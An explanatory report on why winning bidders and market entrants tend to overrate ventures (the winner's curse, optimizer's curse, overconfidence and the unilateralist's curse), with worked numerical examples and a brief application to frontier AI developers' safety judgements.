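# Do the most optimistic win and enter? Evidence from oil leases, start-ups, megaprojects and drug development, and how far it applies to frontier AI

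## The claim, and four explanations that can look alike

Many ventures go to whoever is most willing to take them on. The oil company that bids highest gets the right to drill, and anyone who believes a town needs another restaurant may open one. Different parties make different guesses about what a venture is worth, and the one that goes ahead usually has a high guess. If the guesses scatter around the truth, the highest is probably too high, so the firm that goes ahead may be the one that most overrates the venture. In this report, "optimist selection" means that those who win or enter tend to be those who rated the venture most highly, whatever the cause.

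The idea comes from the oil industry. In 1971, the petroleum engineers Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell claimed that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases year after year (Kagel and Levin, encyclopedia entry *Winner's Curse*). According to an excerpt from a new edition of the book *The Winner's Curse* (Fortune, 2025), the engineers realized that their company won the auctions where its own geologists were particularly hopeful, so its wins were not a random sample of its bids.

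### Five firms and one tract

Suppose five firms want the same piece of seabed, and the oil under it is worth $100 million to any of them, though none of them knows this. Their geologists estimate its value at $60, $85, $100, $115 and $140 million. The average is exactly right, so the geologists as a group are unbiased. To make a profit, each firm bids 80 percent of its own estimate. The firm with the $140 million estimate bids $112 million, wins, and loses $12 million.

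Economists call this kind of sale a common-value auction, because the item is worth the same to every bidder and the bidders differ only in their estimates of that worth. The winner's curse is the loss or disappointment of a winner who mistakenly did not allow for the highest estimate tending to be too high. Kagel and Levin complain that many theorists use the term more loosely, for the gap between what a naive bidder expects and what a bidder should expect after winning, even when every bidder has fully allowed for that gap and so made no mistake.

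### Three questions that often get merged

The firm with the highest estimate usually wins, but this isn't guaranteed, because a bid also depends on how far below its estimate the firm chooses to bid. If the $115 million firm bids 10 percent below its estimate and the $140 million firm bids 30 percent below, the bids are $103.5 million and $98 million, and the more optimistic firm loses. Budgets and drilling costs matter too. In a construction tender, the lowest price wins, so the concern is that the winner will be the firm with the lowest estimate of its costs.

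*Do optimistic people enter more often?* This question is about people before any auction or launch. Comparing founders' confidence with that of people who kept their jobs cannot answer it, as Hogarth and Karelaia show in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*. People judge their own prospects with some error, and those who overestimate them are more likely to start a firm. Founders as a group therefore come out more confident, even if all possible founders are right on average.

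Chwolka and Raith (2023), in *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions*, point out that overconfidence could make entry more likely without being typical of entrants. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 are overconfident. If 40 percent of them start firms and 10 percent of the rest do, there are 40 overconfident founders and 90 others. The overconfident are four times as likely to enter, but make up less than a third of the founders.

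*Do winners do worse than they expected?* Answering this requires a record of what they expected, which is often the hardest thing to get. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler 1988), a column in an economics journal, distinguishes two ways a winner can be "cursed". In the harsher one, the firm pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the milder one, the tract is worth less than the firm's experts estimated, so the firm is disappointed but may still make a profit. If the five firms had each bid 70 percent of their estimates, the winner would have paid $98 million and made $2 million instead of the $42 million it expected.

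A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the others. If all five firms cut their bids enough to allow for the winner's estimate probably being too high, the firm with the highest estimate can still win, and on average it will earn what it planned. Thaler accepts the theoretical result that the winner's curse cannot occur if all bidders are rational, so he counts evidence of it as an anomaly.

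### Four explanations

There are at least four possible explanations for how the firm that lost $12 million came to bid $140 million for the tract, and its accounts would look much the same under any of them.

The firm may always estimate high. Dispositional optimism is a person's or firm's standing tendency to expect better results than occur, and it exists before any selection takes place. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a habit of thought that would produce it. Planners take an "inside view". They concentrate on the details of their own project, build scenarios in which the plan works, and underestimate time and cost even when they know that most similar projects ran over. The paper recommends reference class forecasting, which means predicting a project's outcome from the record of similar finished projects.

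It is unclear how far optimism is a fixed trait. Li (2024), a conference poster, reports that people who overrated themselves on one task did not reliably do so on others, across tasks that included baseball forecasts and guessing weights. A firm could still be consistently biased in the one kind of estimate its business depends on.

Alternatively, the firm's geologists may be as good as anyone's but have happened to overestimate this tract. This is selection on error. Even when estimates are right on average, the highest of several is likely to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that this can happen without rivals: a single decision-maker who ranks several options by unbiased estimates and takes the best should expect it to fall short of its estimate. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, makes the related point that a person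 who chooses the action he thinks most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them.

Under this explanation, the geologists are not at fault, but the firm partly is. Before bidding, it should have recognized that beating four competent rivals would mean its estimate was the highest of five, and lowered the estimate to account for that. Its error is in what it inferred from the estimate, whereas under dispositional optimism the estimate itself is too high.

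A less innocent explanation is that the geologists wrote $100 million and a manager who wanted the project changed the figure before it reached the board. This is strategic misrepresentation, which means reporting a rosier figure than one believes in order to get a project approved. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors quote a British planner on the low budgets submitted for approval: "You will often as a planner know the real costs." When those costs emerge, they surprise the board, funder or taxpayer who relied on the forecast, but not the person who made it.

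*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that errors in small projects that top management ignores come mainly from cognitive bias, while misrepresentation is likely to dominate in big strategic projects. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) uses political and organisational pressure to distinguish where to expect deceit from where to expect honest error. These are reasonable starting guesses, but a project's size is not evidence that anyone lied about it.

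Finally, the firm may have calculated correctly. Suppose the tract instead has one chance in ten of holding oil worth $1.4 billion and nine chances in ten of holding nothing. Its average value is then $140 million. A firm that bids $112 million makes an average profit of $28 million, but loses its whole bid nine times out of ten. A firm that can survive the losses should take this gamble whenever it can. Hogarth and Karelaia report that some economists explain start-ups in the same way, as lotteries with poor odds and very large prizes. Thaler notes in a footnote that even if most books sold at auction fail to earn back their advances, this does not necessarily show a winner's curse if sales are skewed enough.

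Bad luck can ruin any single project, and Flyvbjerg and his co-authors note that managers typically blame it. Over many projects, good and bad luck should roughly cancel, so a persistent shortfall needs another explanation.

### How to tell them apart

Each explanation predicts something that a researcher could in principle look up.

| Explanation | Source of the disappointment | Observation that would separate it from the rest |
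|---|---|---|
| Dispositional optimism | The firm expects too much as a rule | Its estimates also run high on tracts that it lost or never bid for |
| Selection on error | An honest estimate erred upward, and the firm took it at face value | All estimates, the losers' included, average out about right; the winner's shortfall grows with the number of rivals |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Someone reported a rosier figure than they believed | Private forecasts are more sober than published ones |
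| Sensible gamble | A rare large payoff did not come this time | Average returns are good once the rare successes count |

In practice, each of these observations is hard to get or easy to misread. The estimates of those who lost or stayed out are the most informative, and a laboratory can collect them. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) auctioned jars of coins and similar objects, each worth $8. Bidders underestimated the value, at $5.13 on average, yet the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners still overpaid. Outside the laboratory, losing bidders have little reason to publish their estimates, and people who never entered usually leave no record. Hogarth and Karelaia stress that the evidence therefore shows the failed businesses of people who wrongly expected to succeed, but not the opportunities missed by people who wrongly expected to fail.

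A shortfall that grows with the number of rivals fits both selection on error and standing differences between firms. Bazerman and Samuelson reason that an extreme overestimate is far more likely among 26 bidders than among four, so a bidder should discount more heavily as the field grows. The 1971 engineers make the same point in a question Thaler quotes, "how should he feel if he won against 50 others?" But a bigger field is also more likely to contain a habitually optimistic firm. Looking at who wins can help distinguish the two explanations. If chance errors cause the overpayment, the overpaying winner should be a different firm from one sale to the next, and if temperament causes it, the same few firms should keep overpaying.

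Private forecasts rarely become public, but the one for the Sydney Opera House may have. The architect's son said that the published budget was an eighth of the real one. If so, most of the overrun was not a forecasting error. He had an interest in saying this, because his father had been blamed for the overrun.

When successes are rare, average returns over a short record are misleading. A firm that buys ten tracts, each with a one in ten chance of oil, has about a 35 percent chance of finding none. Its purchases would then look foolish, but the results from ten more tracts might change that.

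More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors treat delusion and deception as complementary and acknowledge that the two are often hard to separate. Kagel and Levin think it "exceedingly difficult" to establish a winner's curse from field data, partly because the data are unreliable and partly because other explanations remain plausible. A finding that winners lose money is therefore a good reason to investigate the causes, but it isn't enough to conclude that optimism explains the losses.

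### Three things that "overconfidence" can mean

Much of the evidence on founders and managers is about "overconfidence", a word that covers three different errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates them using the example of a ten-question quiz.

- Overestimation is thinking one's own performance or chances better than they are. A student believes that he got five answers right, and he got three.
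- Overplacement is thinking oneself better than others to a degree that the facts do not support. A student guesses that her score was the best in the class, and half the class beat her.
- Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is accurate. A hundred students are each at least 90 percent sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above it.

Overprecision means being too certain of a forecast, so even someone with a pessimistic forecast can be overprecise. In an auction, it would cause harm at the last step, because a firm that is too sure of its geologists' estimates sees little reason to lower its bid.

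Overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate how well they did but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both tendencies reverse. Moore and Healy argue that this happens because people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. After a surprisingly hard quiz, people's guesses about their own scores stay too close to what they expected beforehand, and their guesses about other people's scores stay even closer.

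This matters for who enters a market because a founder has to beat competitors as well as do the job. Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, found in experiments that entry increased with overplacement and, if anything, decreased with overestimation. People may overplace themselves because of reference group neglect, the failure to consider that their competitors also chose to compete because they think they are good.

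Writers often infer overconfidence from "excess entry", a term that is also ambiguous. Strictly, it means that more firms enter a market than can profit from it. Hogarth and Karelaia use it to mean a high failure rate among entrants, which can arise when people honestly misjudge their own skill, even with no overconfidence in the population. Chwolka and Raith argue that calling a founder overconfident requires a benchmark for how much confidence her information justified, and that outside observers seldom know what she knew.

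### Why the question matters for frontier AI

When an oil company overestimates a tract's value, its shareholders bear most of the loss. But if a frontier AI developer (a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached) overestimates a system's safety, the harm could reach people who own no part of the company and took no part in the decision.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines decisions of this kind. The unilateralist's curse is the increased chance of a harmful act when any one of several well-meaning parties can carry it out alone. In one example, each of twenty countries can cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen judge that this would be a mistake, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everyone. That country need not be selfish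 or biased. It only has to be the one that most overestimated the value of acting. AI companies also have commercial motives, which this model leaves out, so it can describe at most part of their situation.

The cause of a misjudgement also affects what would help. More level-headed executives would help with dispositional optimism, but they would do less about selection on error, which can produce a decision that looks reckless even when everyone in the field is sober, and does so more readily as the field grows. Access to a company's internal forecasts would help with misrepresentation. With a sensible gamble, it matters whether outsiders carry part of the risk. An investor who can lose only her stake may be right to accept a small chance of an enormous gain, while a bystander who shares the danger but holds no stake may be just as right to refuse the same odds.

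## Why the highest of several estimates tends to be too high

The winning firm in the five-firm example overestimated the tract's value by $40 million, which is close to normal for the highest of five estimates. The five geologists' errors had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they scatter) of about $30 million, and the highest of five honest estimates with errors of that size is on average about $35 million too high.

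### How large the overestimate is

Suppose n firms estimate the value of the same tract, and each estimate equals the true value plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. No firm is biased, so each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But with five firms, the highest estimate is too high unless all five are too low, which happens one time in 32.

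The average overestimate is easiest to work out for two firms. The higher of their two estimates equals the midpoint plus half the gap between them. The midpoint is right on average, so the higher estimate is too high by half the gap, on average. If the errors are independent and normal, each with standard deviation σ, the gap averages 1.13σ and the higher estimate is too high by an average of 0.56σ.

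With more firms the arithmetic is longer. The chance that all n errors fall below some level is the chance that one of them does, raised to the power n, and the average of the largest error follows from that. It is always σ times a multiplier that depends only on n. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces the multipliers that Smith and Winkler calculated. Here they are for a tract worth $100 million, with σ equal to $20 million:

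| Number of firms | Multiplier | Average highest estimate ($ million) | Chance that the highest estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 111 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 123 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131 | 0.1% |

The multiplier grows more and more slowly as the number of estimates rises, and with 30 estimates it is still only about two, according to the post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. Better geological data therefore reduces the overestimate more than having fewer rivals does. Halving σ halves the overestimate, while cutting the field from ten firms to five reduces it by only a quarter.

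The exact multipliers depend on the bell curve, but the highest estimate is too high on average under almost any pattern of error in which each firm is right on average. If one firm is chosen before the estimates come in, say the third, its estimate will be right on average, and the highest estimate can never be below it. The highest estimate must therefore be too high on average, unless no other firm's estimate is ever higher than the third's.

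### What a careful bidder does about it

A firm that estimates $123 million has two reasons to think the true value is lower, and one of them would apply even if it had no rivals.

That reason is the record of similar tracts. An estimate can be high because the tract is good or because the geologist erred, and usually it is some of each. If similar tracts have an average value μ and vary around it with standard deviation τ, the best guess after seeing an estimate x is

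μ + k(x − μ), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the estimate toward the average. The fraction k is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences between tracts. If similar tracts average $100 million, and τ and σ are both $20 million, then k is one half and the estimate of $123 million shrinks to about $112 million.

The other reason is that a firm that wins learns that its rivals all made lower estimates, which is more likely if the tract is worth less. Four rivals would all estimate less than $123 million about 59 percent of the time if the tract were worth $100 million, but only about 10 percent of the time if it were worth $120 million. Weighting every possible value in this way lowers the firm's best guess from $112 million to about $100 million.

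A firm that knew nothing about similar tracts would have no average to shrink toward, so it would subtract 1.16σ, or $23 million, from its estimate and also arrive at $100 million. The two methods agree here because this tract is average. The firm that shrinks toward the average will tend to guess too low on an unusually rich tract and too high on a poor one, but over many tracts its errors cancel out and are smaller than the other firm's.

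The firm has to make the second correction before it knows whether it has won. A losing bid costs nothing, so the firm only needs to plan for the case in which its bid wins.

If all five firms correct their estimates in the same way, their ranking stays the same, so the firm with the highest estimate still wins. On average, the tract is worth the winner's corrected estimate, so the winner has to bid less than that to make a profit.

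A firm that corrects its bid is worse off if its rivals don't correct theirs. Suppose its four rivals bid their full estimates while it bids $23 million below its own. It will rarely win, and when it does, its estimate must exceed the highest of theirs by more than $23 million. Such an estimate is probably too high by more than $23 million, so the firm still overpays. The right correction depends on what the rivals do as well as on how many there are. Thaler points out that more rivals give a bidder reason to bid higher, because winning is harder, but also reason to bid lower, because a winning estimate is likely to be too high by more.

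The firm also has to know how far off its geologists' estimates usually are. If it believes that σ is $10 million when σ is really $20 million, it will subtract $12 million instead of $23 million, and its corrected estimate will be about $12 million too high. Overprecision can therefore hurt even a bidder with no tendency to guess high.

### When the rivals share a mistake

Assuming that errors are independent is convenient but often wrong. Rival firms may buy the same seismic survey or rely on the same forecast of the oil price, and a mistake in that forecast affects all their estimates.

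Suppose each firm's error has two parts, one that all the firms share and one of its own. Let ρ be the fraction of the error variance (the square of the standard deviation) that they share. The private part then has standard deviation σ√(1−ρ), and the highest estimate exceeds the true value by

shared error + σ√(1−ρ) × the multiplier for n firms.

The shared error moves every estimate equally, so only the private errors affect who wins. Selection therefore adds less to the overestimate than it would if all the error were private.

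With five firms, σ equal to $20 million and ρ equal to 0.75, the private errors have a standard deviation of $10 million, so selection adds about $12 million instead of $23 million. But the shared error has a standard deviation of about $17 million. If the common oil-price forecast makes this tract look $17 million better than it is, the five estimates will cluster around $117 million and the highest will average $129 million. A winner who correctly allows for having won will subtract $12 million, and the resulting estimate will still be $17 million too high.

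The firm could not detect the shared error from the five estimates, because they lie fairly close together and so make the geologists look competent. Asking more firms barely helps. If the errors were independent, the average of five estimates would have a standard deviation of about $9 million, and further estimates would keep reducing it. With a correlation ρ of 0.75 between errors, the standard deviation is $18 million for five firms and still more than $17 million for a hundred. Shrinking the estimate toward the record of similar tracts does help, because that record comes from outside the group.

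Smith and Winkler make the same point with a smaller example, in which one decision-maker picks whichever of two equally good options looks better, and each estimate is equally likely to be high or low by a fixed amount. The chosen option's estimate is too high 75 percent of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50 percent of the time if they always move together, in which case the result does not fall short of the estimate on average. Smith and Winkler expect errors to be partly correlated in practice. For instance, rival plans for developing one oil field may all depend on a single estimate of how much oil is there.

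Shared errors cancel out on average only if they differ from one tract to the next. If an industry uses the same overly high price forecast for ten years, the error recurs on every tract. The losers' estimates will then be too high as well, as they would be if the whole industry were optimistic by temperament, so comparing firms with each other cannot separate the two explanations. Shared errors can also be too high on average because of how the industry chooses where to explore. If it goes where its common survey method gives the most promising readings, it will tend to pick places where that method overestimates.

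### Disappointment without rivals

The same disappointment can arise without an auction. J. Richard Harrison and James March modelled this in a 1984 article on "postdecision surprises", in which a decision-maker whose estimates of several alternatives are right on average chooses the one that seems best. INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Entrepreneurs Fail* points out that Hogarth and Karelaia's founders are a simpler case, because they choose only between starting a firm and doing nothing. If a venture is worth zero and people enter whenever their estimate is above zero, the average entrant overestimates its value by 0.8σ.

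Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse and gave a general proof of it. They define an option's "true value" as the figure that an analysis with unlimited time and money would produce. That figure is still an average over good and bad luck, so the curse concerns errors in the analysis, not bad luck such as a dry well. The proof assumes only that each estimate is right on average. Because the chosen option has the highest estimate, its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, while its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

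The disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, because then only error separates them. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values were evenly spaced. When neighbouring options were one standard deviation of the estimates apart, the decision-maker picked the best one 73 percent of the time. The original 2006 article put the average disappointment at 0.22 standard deviations, but *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised it to 0.54 after a reader found a mistake in the simulation. With a gap of two standard deviations, it falls to 0.21. Larger differences between options therefore reduce the disappointment, but much more slowly than the 2006 article indicated.

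In the auction, all five bidders wanted the same tract, so a higher estimate did not lead the winner to a more valuable one. Suppose instead that one firm is choosing among five different tracts, whose true values have a standard deviation of $20 million around an average of $100 million, and that the errors in its estimates have the same standard deviation. On average, the highest estimate will be $133 million and the tract it belongs to will be worth about $116 million. The firm is still right to choose that tract, because it will be worth about $16 million more on average than one picked at random, even though it will fall short of its estimate by about the same amount.

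The correction is also simpler for a firm choosing among its own options than for a bidder. The firm shrinks each estimate toward the average for such tracts. It needs no further allowance for having picked the highest, because it has already seen every estimate and learns nothing new from the choice. A bidder does need that allowance, because it cannot see its rivals' estimates and learns something about them by winning.

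Shrinkage can change the choice as well as the forecast when some estimates are more reliable than others, a case that Smith and Winkler include. Suppose tract A has an estimate of $130 million with a standard error of $40 million, and tract B has an estimate of $120 million with a standard error of $10 million. With the same average and spread of true values as before, A's estimate shrinks to $106 million and B's to $116 million, so the firm should take B.

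All this depends on knowing what such ventures are usually worth. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities would come from, and proposes a method that doesn't need them. The firm sets the lowest result it could accept, then chooses the option whose estimate could be off by the most standard errors before the result fell below that minimum. If the firm needs $100 million, B is safer, because it has a margin of two standard errors and A has less than one. If it needs $125 million, only A has any margin. This method avoids guessing an average, but the choice depends on the minimum the firm sets.

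Assuming that the values of ventures follow a bell curve can also mislead a firm. The firm will treat exceptional ventures as almost impossible and attribute nearly all of any very high estimate to error. If a few ventures really are worth fifty times the typical one, as may be true of start-ups, it will lower its highest estimates too much, possibly by a wide margin.

People who make the same kind of decision hundreds of times can learn the average result from their own records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects of experiments selected for launch after randomized trials, or A/B tests, are often overestimated, and proposes a form of shrinkage to correct this. A company considering a venture that nobody has tried has no such record.

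### Rational people who disagree

Van den Steen's finding that people tend to overrate the action they choose rests on a different assumption. People in his model have "differing priors", meaning that they start with different beliefs that don't come from different evidence.

Suppose two executives, Anna and Ben, can each drill one of two sites. Anna gives the northern site a 60 percent chance of oil and the southern site 40 percent, and Ben believes the reverse, so Anna drills in the north and Ben in the south. Each thinks the other has overrated the site they chose by 20 percentage points. If both sites really have a 50 percent chance, each has overrated their own site by 10 points. Each has also underrated the site they rejected by 10 points, so neither is optimistic in general, and neither has reasoned badly.

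Santos-Pinto and Sobel (2005), in *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments*, note that in Van den Steen's model this optimism grows with the number of projects to choose from and with the spread of beliefs about them. Their own model extends the idea to skill. A city driver who thinks good driving is mostly about parking will practise parking, while someone in a cold climate practises driving on ice. Each concludes that he is the better driver because he judges the other by his own standard. People can therefore seem to overrate themselves relative to others without anyone misjudging how well they park.

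The same mechanism produces other habits that look like conceit. Anna expected her site to succeed, so she attributes a dry well to bad luck and a strike to good judgement. *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002) shows that two partners' estimates of their own contributions will often add up to more than 100 percent, and that these biases hinder learning. *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents* (Van den Steen, 2011) shows how overprecision can arise. People give the most weight to information they consider reliable, and they tend to overrate the reliability of that information. The resulting overconfidence tends to increase as they get more data.

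A manager can use Smith and Winkler's method to correct her estimates for the optimizer's curse if she knows roughly how ventures like hers turn out and how large her errors usually are. Each corrected estimate is the average true value of all the options that would look the same to her, so if she chooses the option with the highest corrected estimate, she has no reason to expect it to fall short.

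It is harder for Anna, who could accept Van den Steen's result, agree that it describes Ben, and still see nothing to correct because she believes 60 percent is the right figure for her site. Knowing the result helps her only if she treats her own belief as an estimate that may be wrong, and Ben's disagreement as evidence that it is. How much she should then change her estimate depends on whether she thinks Ben is as good a judge of oil sites as she is.

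## Why too many go ahead when each decides alone

An auction has one winner, but any number of people can open restaurants. Anyone who rates their own chances highly enough can go ahead, so several people can overestimate them and all enter.

### Failure without overconfidence

Suppose 1,000 people are each thinking of opening a restaurant. Their abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and so do their judgements of their own abilities. The correlation between the two is 0.5, so people who rate themselves highly tend to be better, but with many exceptions. A restaurant succeeds if its owner's ability is above 1, and people open one if they judge their ability to be above 1.

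About 159 people open restaurants and 96 of them fail, a failure rate of 61 percent, even though people's judgements are right on average. Another 96 people could have succeeded but underrated themselves and stayed out. The town therefore gets as many restaurants as it has people able to run one, but most of the owners are not those people. A high failure rate does not by itself show that too many people entered.

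The founders' mistake was to take their own judgements at face value. With a correlation of 0.5, people who rate their ability at 1.5 have an average ability of only 0.75. If everyone halved their rating to correct for this, only those who had first rated themselves above 2 would enter. About 23 people would open restaurants, and 42 percent of them would still fail.

Hogarth and Karelaia built a model of this kind in which potential founders know how unreliable their judgements are. A founder pays a small fixed cost and, if she succeeds, earns more the further her ability exceeds the bar. She enters if she expects to gain on average. The simulations also cover populations that rate themselves too low or too high. These are the results for a correlation of 0.5, in an easy market where 69 percent of people could succeed and a hard one where 16 percent could:

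| Average self-rating | Easy market: share who enter | Easy market: entrants who fail | Hard market: share who enter | Hard market: entrants who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low by 0.9 | 46% | 15% | 0.1% | 22% |
| Right | 79% | 24% | 1.4% | 38% |
| Too high by 0.9 | 95% | 29% | 9.5% | 55% |

Some entrants fail in every row, even the first, where people underrate themselves by almost one standard deviation on average. Hogarth and Karelaia describe this as failure "even when everyone is underconfident", which slightly overstates it, because 18 percent of people in that row still overrate themselves. In the hard market, every founder who fails is among that 18 percent, since people enter only if they rate themselves well above the bar.

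In the hard market, the failure rate can be high even when too few people enter. When self-ratings are right on average, only 1.4 percent of people enter, although 16 percent could have succeeded, and 38 percent of those who enter still fail.

Overconfidence does make failure more common, so the model doesn't rule it out among founders. But most people running firms in a hard market will have overrated themselves, whether or not people in general do. Hogarth and Karelaia expect this effect to be strongest after a technological change, when people have little basis for judging their own skill.

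Better judgement reduces both missed opportunities and failures. When the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the failure rate in the hard market falls from 38 to 8 percent. Raising everyone's confidence also reduces missed opportunities, but it adds failures. Hogarth and Karelaia therefore disagree with people who argue that overconfident founders are good for society because a few of their many attempts succeed.

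### When one is enough

A failed restaurant mostly hurts its owner, but in the unilateralist's curse, as with the twenty countries and the sulfate particles, one party's decision affects everybody.

In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, N parties all want to act only if the act would do good overall. Each estimates the act's value with an independent error, and acts if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is V and F(x) is the chance that an error falls below x, the chance that at least one party acts is

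1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the act's harm equals one standard deviation of these errors. Each party then has a 16 percent chance of acting. The chance that at least one acts is 58 percent with five parties and 82 percent with ten. If the harm is only a fifth of a standard deviation, the chance that at least one of five parties acts rises to 93 percent.

Shared errors weaken the effect, as they do in an auction. If the parties' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the chance is about 0.33 with five parties and 0.40 with ten.

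One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. He reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they became the country's most hated pest.

The same reasoning applies in reverse when any one party can block a proposal. Too many good proposals then fail, because the most pessimistic party decides. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council may be examples of this, although others plainly reflect national interests.

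### The proposed remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which parties in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

The parties can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may be slow, and it is self-defeating when the dispute is about whether to release the information. They may still disagree after hearing everything.

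If the parties can't talk, each can correct its own estimate as a careful bidder does, and act only if the corrected estimate is still positive. Suppose that possible acts are worth zero on average and that their values vary as much as the errors in the estimates do. With two parties, each should then act only if its uncorrected estimate is more than 0.54 times the standard deviation of the errors. With four, the estimate should be more than 1 standard deviation.

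The remaining approach is to change who decides without changing anyone's beliefs, which the paper summarizes as "comply in action, defy in thought." The parties can follow existing laws and customs, or hold a vote. According to the paper, letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias, but is unlikely to be adopted. A more realistic example is from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety. They kept to the agreement until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

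These rules perform very differently under the model's assumptions. The table gives the chance that a group of five parties carries out an act that is harmful by one standard deviation, and the chance that it carries out one that is equally beneficial.

| Rule | Harmful act goes ahead | Beneficial act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each party acts on its own estimate | 58% | 99.99% |
| One party, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
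| Each party acts only if its estimate is above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The parties act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |

Voting does well here partly because the errors are independent. In practice, the result also depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't carry out the act because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never acquired the means. A vote limited to those who can act excludes these people, so it is biased toward going ahead.

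### Would sensible people hold back anyway?

The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the formula but objects to how people use it. The formula assumes that every party simply acts on its own estimate, but the post argues that rational parties with the same goals would not do this, even if they could not communicate. The argument comes from a model of juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998).

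Suppose five scientists are each deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery. Publishing is as likely to be good as bad, and each scientist's private impression is right 75 percent of the time. One of them, Carla, thinks it would be good. Her choice matters only if the other four stay silent, because otherwise the discovery comes out anyway. If the others act on their impressions, their silence means that four equally competent people think publishing would be bad. The odds that it would be good are then 1 to 27, so she should stay silent too.

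Everyone acting on their own impression is therefore not an equilibrium, meaning a situation where nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Everyone staying silent isn't one either. If the others would stay silent whatever they thought, Carla learns nothing from their silence, so she should trust her own impression and publish.

Scientists can escape this loop by randomizing. In the equilibrium where all five behave alike, a scientist who thinks publishing would be good does so 43 percent of the time. A harmful discovery then gets published 43 percent of the time (the match is a coincidence), compared with 76 percent if everyone acts on their impression. With fifteen scientists, it gets published 43 percent of the time if they randomize and 99 percent if they act on their impressions. Adding still more scientists lowers the chance under randomizing only to about 42 percent.

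So rational parties avoid near-certain disaster, but they still do badly. When there are five of them, they also withhold a beneficial discovery 14 percent of the time. Counting both kinds of mistake, they are wrong 29 percent of the time, while one scientist chosen by lot would be wrong 25 percent of the time and a majority vote only 10 percent. Caution worked better in the earlier table because estimates there came in degrees, so a party could wait for an unusually high one, whereas Carla's evidence is only "good" or "bad".

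Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved more generally that if identical parties can't communicate and all follow the same strategy, the best such strategy is an equilibrium. He added that they could plausibly do even better if someone gave them different roles, as choosing one scientist by lot does here.

Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. Under a unanimity rule, one vote to acquit blocks a conviction, so a juror who doubts the defendant's guilt is in Carla's position. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six people in an equivalent situation. Many voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The groups' final decisions fit the theory less well.

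### What the reply needs

Carla's reasoning works only if the others' silence is evidence that publishing would be harmful, which requires that they all share the same aims. If one colleague is silent because he fears for his job and another because she wants to publish first elsewhere, their silence is weak evidence about whether publishing is in the public interest.

Parties can also differ in how much risk they will accept. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) models organizations whose members have different preferences, and finds that an organization is far more likely to accept a risky bet when one member's approval is enough than when everyone must agree. The member most willing to take risks gets their way without misestimating anything. Telling that member to allow for error would not help, because the members disagree about which risks are worth taking.

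Carla also needs to know how many others have considered the question. Suppose each party believes there are only two of them and sets its bar at 0.54, following the earlier calculation. An act that is harmful by one standard deviation then goes ahead 12 percent of the time if there really are two parties, but 47 percent of the time if there are ten. Carla could also make the opposite mistake, by counting the silence of people who never thought of the idea as evidence against it.

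Finally, she needs to know how reliable everyone is, including herself. If she believes that her impressions are right 99 percent of the time and her colleagues' are right 75 percent of the time, she will publish even if she is sure that all four disagree. The reply therefore protects least against people who are overconfident in their own judgement, and they are the most likely to act alone.

The starting odds that publishing is good may also be unknown. Ryan (2019), in *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, studied jurors who know only a range for the odds of innocence and guard against the worst case within it. They can't decide by considering only the case where their vote is decisive. Under a unanimity rule, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant still doesn't shrink to zero as the jury grows.

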